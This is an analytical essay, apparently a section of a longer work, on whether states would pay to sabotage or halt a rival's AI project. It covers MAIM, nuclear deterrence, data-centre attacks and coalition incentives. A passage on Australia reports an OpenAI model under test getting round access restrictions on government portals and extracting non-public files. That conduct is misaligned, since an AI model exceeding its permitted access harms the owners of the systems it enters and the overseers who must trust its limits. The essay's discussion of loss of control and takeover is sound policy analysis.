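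China may hold back because American data centres are an ocean away, whereas Korea, where it did fight, is on its border. It has not fought a war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, China condemned the attack but sent no forces to help its partner. China has kept up its patrols off Somalia for so long partly because nobody there could retaliate.

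China's leaders also seem to think that waiting will do them little harm. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic quoted in AsiaOne's account of the Shenzhen summit, says Xi aims to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says that China has learned to keep its promises step by step, which preserves its leverage. And a country only months behind may find it easier to catch up than to stop the leading country. Waiting makes much less sense if the leading country's next model could put it permanently out of reach, so China's behaviour would depend a good deal on whether Chinese leaders believed that.

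China's reluctance to fight far from home is good evidence about whether it would use air strikes or naval blockades, but poor evidence about export bans, which work at any distance, or sabotage by hackers. Suppose that a successful American project would harm China by 300 units, that no other state would act to stop it, and that China would gain 20 units privately by acting.

| Chinese action | Chance of success | Total cost, c + r | Net gain if b = 300 | Net gain if b = 1,000 |
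|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict rare earths | 10% | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Sabotage data centres | 20% | 100 | −20 | 120 |

With 300 at stake, China restricts rare earths and leaves the data centres alone, which would fit its behaviour since 2017. With 1,000 at stake, sabotage becomes the better choice. Both readings of China's record could therefore be correct, at different levels of fear. China has done nothing since 1950 that shows how it would act at the higher level, and the men who made the 1950 decision are dead.

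Even if China acted to stop an American AI project, few of its usual critics would call it a contributor. Russia might be glad to see the project fail and would have contributed nothing. South Korea and Poland rely on American protection and would probably count the failure as a loss. Some members of China's new AI organisation might fear American dominance enough to welcome the result, but they have just joined a body that promises them more AI, and they would have trouble explaining why denying technology was acceptable when China did it.

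## Which states a rival's AI breakthrough would threaten most

In Walt's account of threat, a nearby rival is more dangerous than a distant one, partly because armies are hard to move and supply. Distance doesn't limit software in this way, so it is a poor guide to exposure (b in the decision rule). How the harm would arrive is a more useful guide. A breakthrough could weaken another state's nuclear deterrent, tip a territorial dispute, make cyberattacks easier, or put people out of work and leave their country dependent on a foreign supplier. The AI system could also escape its makers' control.

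### Finding a rival's nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker, known as second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there are three ways to take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launched in reply.

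*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, raises the possibility that AI could create a "transparent ocean" where submarines can't hide, and could pinpoint mobile launchers on land. It compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine could lose its cities. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, recordings of submarine noise and netting over roads. No attacker can rehearse on the real targets.

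Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that high costs rather than physical limits have protected these weapons. Radar satellites could spot submarines' wakes, laser satellites could detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow them. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles wins any spending contest. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 for the country leading in AI, that country could win the contest by building interceptors.

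A tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two rocket companies, research and administration account for 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. With a threefold saving, the interceptor would still cost about $3.3 million, more than three times as much as the missile. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, because design and testing account for most of the price of many parts.

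The threat depends largely on whether AI gives the leading state a military advantage faster than rivals can respond. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and have time to build decoys, but they might not notice better software for analysing intelligence that the leading state already collects. Winter-Levy accepts that this could create a dangerous period. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even nuclear states can only gain time if they lack comparable AI.

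Other writers doubt that any country will get far enough ahead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls the race too close for one country to break away and dominate, because Chinese laboratories usually trail American ones by months. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the same reason for doubt. A lead of a few months could still matter if AI began to improve itself very quickly, but armed forces would need time to test and adopt what it invented.

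### Which arsenals have the least to spare

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates that China has about 620 warheads. Russia has more than 4,000 and India fewer than 200. The table shows how many of each country's warheads would survive an attack.

| Share destroyed | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | at least 400 | fewer than 20 |
| 99% | 6 | at least 40 | 1 or 2 |

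Specialists disagree about whether the difference between these rows matters. Winter-Levy describes a common view among academics that even a tenth of China's or Russia's arsenal would be devastating, so only total success is worth having. But American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If they still think so, AI could give the United States more leverage over China even without finding every warhead.

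An American breakthrough would therefore threaten China's deterrent more than Russia's. Chinese analysts are already worried, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which follows Chinese military writing. China is adding hundreds of missile silos, but CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* judges that its forces are still vulnerable because silos are a poor way to survive a disarming attack. Semafor reports that forecasters expect China to have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even then, an attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave ten.

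The United States has less to fear from a Chinese breakthrough because its submarines sail straight into the open ocean, whereas Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps where the US Navy often tracked them. But the United States replaces its submarines slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that builders began the first of the new Columbia class in 2020, will finish it in 2031, and expect the class to serve until late in the century. Submarines carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons, so an AI that made submarines easy to find would expose its whole deterrent. Japan has no nuclear weapons and would suffer if the United States became too afraid to protect it.

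A nuclear war would also hurt countries that had no part in the rivalry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that using AI in military decisions could make a major war more likely, even if neither side had found the other's submarines.

### Disputed territory

A much smaller lead could matter where two countries already dispute territory, because the stronger side might need to win only one local fight. Taiwan has the most to lose, since China claims the whole island. Japan could lose some uninhabited islands, and India could lose territory in the Himalayas. India's nuclear weapons also limit how far China could safely escalate.

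AI does not obviously favour the attacker. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resilience to cyberattack. Better deception could help Taiwan hide its missile launchers, but mass probably favours China, which has far more factories.

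Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both. But those wars were long attempts to control hostile populations, and China would need much less political skill to hold a mountain pass.

Proximity still matters where territory is at stake, as Walt would expect, but China could also lose from an American breakthrough across the Pacific. If American AI made Taiwan easy to defend, China would have to give up hope of taking the island by force.

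### The break-ins in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. By the usual measures, Australia had almost nothing to fear from an American AI company, since it is an American ally about 12,000 kilometres from San Francisco.

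OpenAI was testing the model and had asked it to find out how much the Australian government spent on medicine. According to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), the model got round restrictions on a health statistics portal and opened files that were not public. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, and apologised.

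The harm was small. OpenAI says the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) describes a second case, in which a model extracted unpublished fire statistics from a state agency in New South Wales. So the episode is good evidence that AI can reach a distant ally, but weak evidence that it would do serious damage there. The model went to Australian websites to answer a question about Australia, and a question about another country might have led it to that country's websites instead.

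An alliance protects a country against hostile decisions, but nobody in Washington had decided to attack Australia. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without any political decision.

How much a deliberate cyberattack would hurt a country depends on what it has online and how well those systems are defended. Rich countries have more services to disrupt, while poorer ones may have older systems and fewer specialists. Rivals of the country leading in AI have the most to fear, since they would be its most likely targets and the last to get its best defensive tools. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

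Australia did not try to slow OpenAI down. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, recommends that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents by a deadline. It also recommends encouraging the leading companies to do more research in Australia, which would give the government more leverage over them. The decision rule would not predict a stronger response, because so little harm was done.

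### Lost jobs and foreign suppliers

AI could harm a country's economy without being used to hack anything. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng fears that it will cause unemployment and deepen inequality. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di also expects other countries to become the decisive battleground between American and Chinese AI, and wants China to win them over with open-source models and low prices. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that this spread of Chinese systems endangers American security however far ahead American AI may be (CNAS 2026).

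India may be especially exposed to a rival's AI breakthrough, because it earns around $200 billion a year from selling software and business services abroad. But stopping China's project would not save jobs in those industries if American AI could do the same work.

A country that buys its AI from abroad may want both projects to continue. Suppose Brazil would lose 30 units if it depended on one foreign supplier, which could raise prices or cut it off, but only 10 if it could choose between two. Stopping either project would leave Brazil 20 units worse off, so on these grounds its b is negative. America's allies are in a similar position. An American breakthrough would strengthen their protector but also make them more dependent on it, and a Chinese alternative might get them better terms even if they never used it.

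### Loss of control

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity while pursuing its own goals, as separate from war, misuse and authoritarian rule. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of loss of control for many years. They consider it the default result of building superintelligence soon, with human extinction as the likely outcome. Many AI researchers think it much less likely. In the Australian break-in, the model did something its makers had not intended, and they took about two months to notice, but it came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

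If Barnett and Scher are right, neither distance, nuclear weapons nor an alliance with the builder would protect a state, and the builder would be in as much danger as everyone else.

States can be less likely to act when a danger threatens them all equally, even if the danger is much greater. In the first section's example, five states stood to lose 320 in all, but only A gained enough to pay the price of 50 alone, so it was the obvious one to act. Now suppose the danger is loss of control and each state would lose 200. An attempt that works half the time is worth 100 to each of them, so any of them would pay if no other state would, but none has a special reason to go first. If each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting, each acts about 16 per cent of the time. The total at stake has risen from 320 to 1,000, yet there is a 42 per cent chance that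 nobody acts.

The five could avoid this by agreeing on who should act. They could also try to persuade the builder to stop, since it shares the danger and would face no retaliation for halting its own project.

### How exposed each state is

Loss of control would threaten every state in this table equally. The other ratings are rough judgements.

| State | Whose breakthrough | Nuclear deterrent | Territory | Cyberattack | Jobs and dependence |
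|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | American | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Russia | American | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| United States | Chinese | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Taiwan | Chinese | Has none | Very high | High | Medium |
| Japan | Chinese | Relies on the US | Medium | High | Medium |
| India | Chinese | High | Medium | High | High |
| Australia | American | Relies on the US | Low | Medium | Medium |
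| Brazil | Either | Has none | Low | Medium | Medium |

Taiwan has the most to lose from a Chinese breakthrough because it could lose its independence, but it may not be able to stop one. China probably has the most to lose from an American breakthrough, though that depends heavily on the ratings in the nuclear column. Most of those ratings should be low if Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right, which would give China much less reason to risk a confrontation. If Pimpale is right, China has a strong reason to act, and to act early, because sabotage would achieve little once the United States had trained sufficiently capable systems.

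### States that cannot tell how exposed they are

Governments may not know which of these dangers to worry about. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers from Perry World House, debates whether human-level AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. In the second case, a state might have more to fear from terrorists than from the country that built the AI.

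A state that is unsure how much a rival's success would hurt it has reason to wait. Suppose it would lose either 20 or 200, with equal probability. An attempt to stop the project costs 50 and works half the time, and no other state will act. Acting now is worth 5 on average (half of 110, minus 50). If the state waits a year, it will learn which figure is right, but an attempt will then work only 40 per cent of the time. It would act only if the figure was 200, for an average gain of 30. There is an even chance of that, so waiting is worth 15, three times as much as acting now. Acting now would be better only if a year's delay cut the chance of success below 30 per cent.

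Nuclear war is also easier to picture than losing the AI race. As Winter-Levy puts it, "States know what nuclear war looks like", but nobody knows how bad it would be if another state won. A government might well prefer that uncertainty to a war with a nuclear power.

Doubt can also make a government act too soon. Pimpale expects states that merely believe their deterrents are at risk to build more weapons, plan to launch them at the first warning, and target each other's AI industries.

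A worried state could also spend money protecting itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A state keeps most of the benefit of its own defences, so free-riding is much less of a problem.

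However, such defences could leave other states worse off. Suppose state A spends 10 on its own defences and cuts its potential loss from 120 to 70. An attempt to stop the project is then worth only 35 to A, less than the price of 50, so A, the only one of the five states that would have paid for it alone, no longer does. The other four remain as exposed as before. Resilience would also be little use against loss of control if Barnett and Scher are right about its consequences.

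### Could middle powers act together?

Middle powers such as Australia, Japan and Brazil have much less AI of their own than the United States or China, which gives them a reason to work together. But they would form a k-group only if stopping a project was worth the whole cost of stopping it to them.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it everywhere. Middle powers could campaign for this and help with the monitoring. But the United States and China have the leading projects, so a halt would achieve little unless both joined.

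Some middle powers could pressure the leaders by withholding supplies. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, memory and chips that American AI companies need. If each would lose 60 from an American project's success, and a joint embargo had an even chance of stopping it, the embargo would be worth 30 to each and 120 to all four. If each lost 20 in sales, together they would still gain 40 before any retaliation. But the United States could respond by withdrawing its military protection, and Taiwan alone would probably lose far more than 40 from that, so on these figures the four are not a k-group.

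If these states feared loss of control and each expected to lose 400, the same embargo would be worth 800 to them. They would gain from it unless they lost more than 720 to retaliation. So whether they form a k-group may depend less on their wealth than on whether they believe warnings like Barnett and Scher's.

A wider coalition would also struggle to agree on a target. Japan and India worry about China, while Brazil has no quarrel with China and sells it large amounts of soybeans and iron ore. Pakistan wants more access to AI. Only the danger of losing control of an AI system would give them all the same reason to act, whichever country was building it, but governments have less direct evidence for that danger than for any other.

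Incident reporting would be an easier place to start. PM&C wants prompt and detailed information from AI companies, along with international cooperation on standards and oversight. A company could threaten to withhold its models from Australia if the rules there were too strict, but withholding them from ten countries with the same rules would be harder. Reporting would give governments a better idea of how exposed they are, and sooner than emails to an inbox that staff check once a day, though it would not stop anyone's project.

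## Could one state stop a peer's AI project?

Almost every state that has attacked a rival's nuclear programme did so when the rival had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China are peers, meaning each could retaliate against the other on a similar scale. The best-known argument that peers would still sabotage each other's AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

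### What MAIM proposes

If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to disarm its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, they would be in danger anyway. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it is complete, whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help much, since an American pledge of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They worry most about "intelligence recursion", a form of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems do all the research themselves.

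A worried state would begin by spying on the project. It could then covertly interfere with model training, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres or their power supply. Each step would be a warning to the target that worse might follow. The hope is that a state that knows this in advance will not try for dominance.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike a peer, could not hit American cities, and outsiders still cannot account for its enriched uranium.

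Barnett and Scher think the stability of such an arrangement would depend on how well states can see each other's projects, how able they are to sabotage them, and how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level (the breakout time). Supporters of MAIM therefore want governments to discuss which projects they would attack, accept inspections and avoid hardening their data centres. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a model without keeping out a rival's spies.

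### Who would pay

Under MAIM, each great power would watch its rivals' AI projects and sabotage them to protect itself, without needing a coalition. The state that sabotaged a project would pay for its own spies and face the retaliation alone, while every other state that feared the project would benefit without contributing.

The group would be privileged in Olson's sense, meaning that at least one member would gain enough to act alone. It would perhaps have two such members, since both China and Russia might be able to sabotage an American project. That could cause delay, because each might wait for the other. Suppose an American breakthrough would do China 400 units of harm, and a sabotage attempt has a one-in-four chance of preventing it but would bring China 80 units of harm, including retaliation. The attempt would prevent 100 units of expected harm, for a net gain of 20, so China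 should act if no one else will. But it should wait if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that Russia will act instead.

A saboteur with its own AI project also gets a private gain (g), because it catches up or moves further ahead. But sabotage by a competitor may also provoke more retaliation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own.

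Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives a rough probability for each:

| Claim | Probability, if the earlier claims hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works. The first two give a 42 per cent chance that China delays the United States by at least six months. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that sabotage could succeed and MAIM still fail, because the United States might carry on after the delay.

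### Detecting the project

A saboteur has to know which project will become dangerous and roughly when. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would often get this wrong. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and does not show up on a satellite image. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less than comparable American models, and officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A breakthrough might also come too fast for a rival to respond. Even good spying could cause trouble, because the target cannot tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its methods.

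A state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. Such mistakes could be common even with fairly good intelligence. Suppose China has ten large AI projects, one of them dangerous, and American spies have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the dangerous one and a 20 per cent chance of flagging each harmless one. On average they would flag 0.8 dangerous projects and 1.8 harmless ones. If the United States attacked every flagged project, about seven in ten attacks would hit a harmless one.

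Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they recommend would improve it. They may be right about the cause, but a government that had to decide before inspections existed would still have poor intelligence.

They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, worries that it could take only days or weeks. Even several months might be tight. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor, a single building, about four months after showing Washington its evidence.

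Another difficulty, which Wildeford and Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is that AI improves in small steps, so a state could keep taking steps that each seem too minor to justify an attack. A missile launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter, just as people obey laws that rely on words like "reasonable". But courts settle what "reasonable" means, and no court would do this for two nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that recursion, when AI replaces human AI researchers, is a usable red line. AI already assists those researchers, though, so it may not be obvious when it has begun to replace them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) allows that even the arrival of human-level AI might not be a distinct event, or one that outsiders could observe.

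### Many data centres and several developers

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, criticised MAIM within days of MAIM's publication. Its main military objection, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres across all its regions, according to a Chinese government-affiliated institute cited in Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025).

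Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. If so, an attacker could ignore most of the 250, some of which may only have been announced, but it would still have to disable every site that could take over the work. If an attack on any one site works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of disabling all of them is 59 per cent for five sites and 12 per cent for twenty.

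Each country also has several AI projects. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems, and Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States. An attack that crippled a country's leading company might set that country back only a few months, because the second company would take the lead.

### Hardened and hidden sites

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a determined government could put data centres underground or spread training across many places. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They think that hardening its projects anyway would confirm a state's hostile intentions, but a state might do this only because it fears theft.

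Many American specialists already want more protection. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Some of the report's contributors work for companies that sell AI security, but they disclose this, and RAND had the work independently reviewed. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recommends that the United States protect its data centres against power disruption and physical attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could use proven technology today to build sites that protect models from the most capable states. Those sites would run finished models rather than train new ones, and they might not survive a missile because the design mainly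 guards against theft and tampering.

MAIM thus requires each great power to leave its most valuable projects open to attack by its main rival, though each would be safer if it alone hardened its projects. States have accepted similar vulnerability before. Barnett and Scher cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

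### Copied models and know-how

Bombing a data centre might not destroy the model trained there, because copies of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) may survive elsewhere. CNAS (2026) points out that the weights of many Chinese models are already public. The researchers would also keep their knowledge unless the strike killed them.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that China has less need for sabotage if it can steal the best American models, because it may never fall far enough behind to fear domination. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their article, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Delaney notes that China might still fall behind with the same models because it has fewer chips.

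Theft is attractive to the state that carries it out because it is less likely than an attack to provoke retaliation, and the state gets to keep the model. But other states benefit much less. Brazil might prefer two powerful suppliers to one, but if the danger is that humans will lose control of the system, a second copy in another country increases that danger.

Barnett and Scher argue that stopping a project would be harder once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because even a small surviving stock of chips may then be enough to reach a dangerous level quickly. States might have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones. No outsider could be sure of achieving this by force, and Barnett and Scher think even a voluntary deletion would be difficult to confirm.

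### How fast a target could rebuild

A large data centre can need gigawatts of electricity, and Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that connecting one to the grid can take years in parts of the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Both suggest that the damage would last.

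The target would not have to wait for new buildings, though. If its leading project used a fifth of the country's AI chips and an attacker destroyed three-quarters of all the chips, the government could still restore the project to full size by taking most of the remaining chips from other users. The attack might also persuade the government to take over AI development and put more chips into it than before.

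New chips would also keep arriving. Suppose a country's stock doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it but does not interrupt deliveries. The stock would return to its old level in about 11 months. It would reach four times that level in about 27 and a half months, compared with 24 without the attack. If a dangerous system needed that much computing power, the attack would delay it by only about three and a half months. The real delay could be longer, because investors might be afraid to pay for new sites, and those sites would need power.

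To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to cut off new chips as well. American companies get most of their advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, so attacking the American supply would also mean attacking Taiwan. An embargo would do less damage, but it would need the cooperation of every country that makes an essential part, as the United States found with its controls on China.

### If the target keeps going

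The RAND paper expresses doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. If success would be worth 100 to the target, the project costs 20, and sabotage works 70 per cent of the time, carrying on is still worth 10 on average (30 per cent of 100, minus 20), while giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

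Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that kept going, because it would push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. In the example, if protection raised the project's cost from 20 to 35 and sabotage still worked 70 per cent of the time, the state would lose 5 on average by carrying on. But if protection also cut sabotage's success rate to 50 per cent, the state would gain 15 on average. The reply therefore holds only if protection is expensive and does not work very well.

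A state that can't deter its rival might try sabotaging the rival's AI project repeatedly. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of causing a six-month delay, three independent attempts cause nine months of delay on average, though there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them works.

Real attempts would not be independent. After Iran discovered Stuxnet, it could fix the flaws the program had used, and an American or Chinese company could do the same. The last two columns show what happens if the target learns from each attempt.

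| Attempt | Chance, if independent | Average delay | Chance, if the target learns | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 3 months | 50% | 3 months |
| Second | 50% | 3 months | 30% | 1.8 months |
| Third | 50% | 3 months | 10% | 0.6 months |
| Total | | 9 months | | 5.4 months |

If each month of delay is worth 10 to the saboteur and each attempt costs it 20, the first attempt is worth making because it causes 3 months of delay, worth 30. The second is not, because it causes only 1.8 months, worth 18. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of usable methods could eventually fall to zero.

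Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. If the saboteur's spies have identified the wrong project, all three attempts will probably fail. The average delay could still be nine months if each attempt had an even chance of success. But in the extreme case where all three always succeed or fail together, there is an even chance of no delay. Delays also don't always add up. Two attacks that disable different parts of a project during the same six months may delay it by only six months.

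### Retaliation by a nuclear power

Under the US government's 2018 nuclear policy, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. For example, if China rates the harm from domination at 1,000 and the harm from nuclear war at 10,000, a missile strike with a 30 per cent chance of preventing domination would reduce the expected harm from domination by 300. China should hold back if it sees more than a 3 per cent chance that the strike will lead to nuclear war, because the expected harm from war would then exceed 300.

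Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, since a project can fail whoever sabotaged it. Their reply concerns retaliation by the saboteur, but the target can also retaliate, and fear of this may stop the saboteur from acting.

One of their own examples also counts against them. To show that vague red lines can deter, they point out that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid with such an attack. If the threat is the reason, it may also deter rivals from cutting the power to American data centres.

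A more convincing reply is that norms could change. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments may come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war. If the target's own leaders shared that view, they might respond less violently to sabotage. But in 1964 American officials would not risk a war with China to delay its bomb, even though China could not yet strike back with nuclear weapons.

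Smaller acts of sabotage are less likely to start a war but, as with Stuxnet, they are also less likely to stop the project.

### The United States, China and smaller states

China would probably find it easier to spy on American projects than the reverse. Arnold describes security at American labs as "shockingly lax", while China's government has close ties to its companies and fewer limits on surveillance at home. A 2025 report found all the new American AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). However, American analysts can study China's open models.

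China may not yet fear a rival's AI project enough to attack it. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for human-level AI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). CNAS finds that human-level AI is moving up Beijing's priorities, though it is not the main goal there as it is in Silicon Valley.

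Some interference is much cheaper than an attack. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that operators working for Beijing ran covert campaigns to influence the American debate about AI and technology policy. If such a campaign helped to delay a few data centres, it would cost China very little and would be unlikely to start a war. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in linking their opponents to China, but it also describes the debate as legitimate.

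The United States has more ways to pressure China, including its control over chips, but it does not seem to have decided what it would do. In August 2026, CNAS was still recommending an exercise to explore at what point, and by what means, Washington might try to keep China from reaching human-level AI. CNAS also advised preparing to copy or steal the technology if China developed it first, so it does not assume that the United States could stop China.

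Russia has nuclear weapons but little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might even prefer a preventive war if it couldn't disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models. A six-month delay would help China catch up with the United States, but it would leave Russia about as far behind as before. Russia would need the delays to continue indefinitely, or would have to use them to negotiate limits.

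A smaller state without nuclear weapons has fewer options. Iran's drones disabled Amazon data centres in the Gulf, but those were nearby, and American AI development continued. Brookings suggests that shortages of power and equipment could push a meaningful share of American AI infrastructure abroad, which would put more of it within reach of such states. Even so, a small state would probably suffer far more from American retaliation than it would gain from delaying American AI development by a few months.

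Mazarr hopes that none of these states will have to make the choice. He thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no state will suddenly be able to dominate the others. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse and defend its own. Under this plan, as under Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy, no state would try to stop another's project. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that a recursion could turn a small lead into a decisive one before those defences were ready.

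### When one payer is enough

One state could probably delay a peer's project by several months, at least the first time it tried. That may be enough if the state is close behind, or if the two governments are already negotiating and need more time. Its chances would be best early, while the project depended on a few sites that the target could not quickly replace. It would also need a method that did not make nuclear retaliation likely. If the benefit to that state alone outweighed the expense and risk, no other state would have to contribute.

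A state would almost certainly need a peer's consent to stop the peer's AI project for years. Only the target's government can delete its models, let inspectors count its chips and keep its researchers from starting again. In return, the state that wants the halt would mainly offer limits on its own AI. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. In the repeated-attempt example, a single sabotage attempt leaves the saboteur 10 ahead. A two-year halt would be worth 240 to that state, so it could give up as much as 230 of its own AI gains and do no worse than by sabotage. The target would also have to gain, perhaps from a matching slowdown and an end to the sabotage.

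A coalition is necessary when other states could keep the project going, for example by selling it chips or hosting its data centres. If China agreed to a halt but its companies could rent computing power in Malaysia or Brazil, those governments would also have to take part. Such governments could make it more expensive for a nuclear power to refuse a halt, but they could not force it to accept one.
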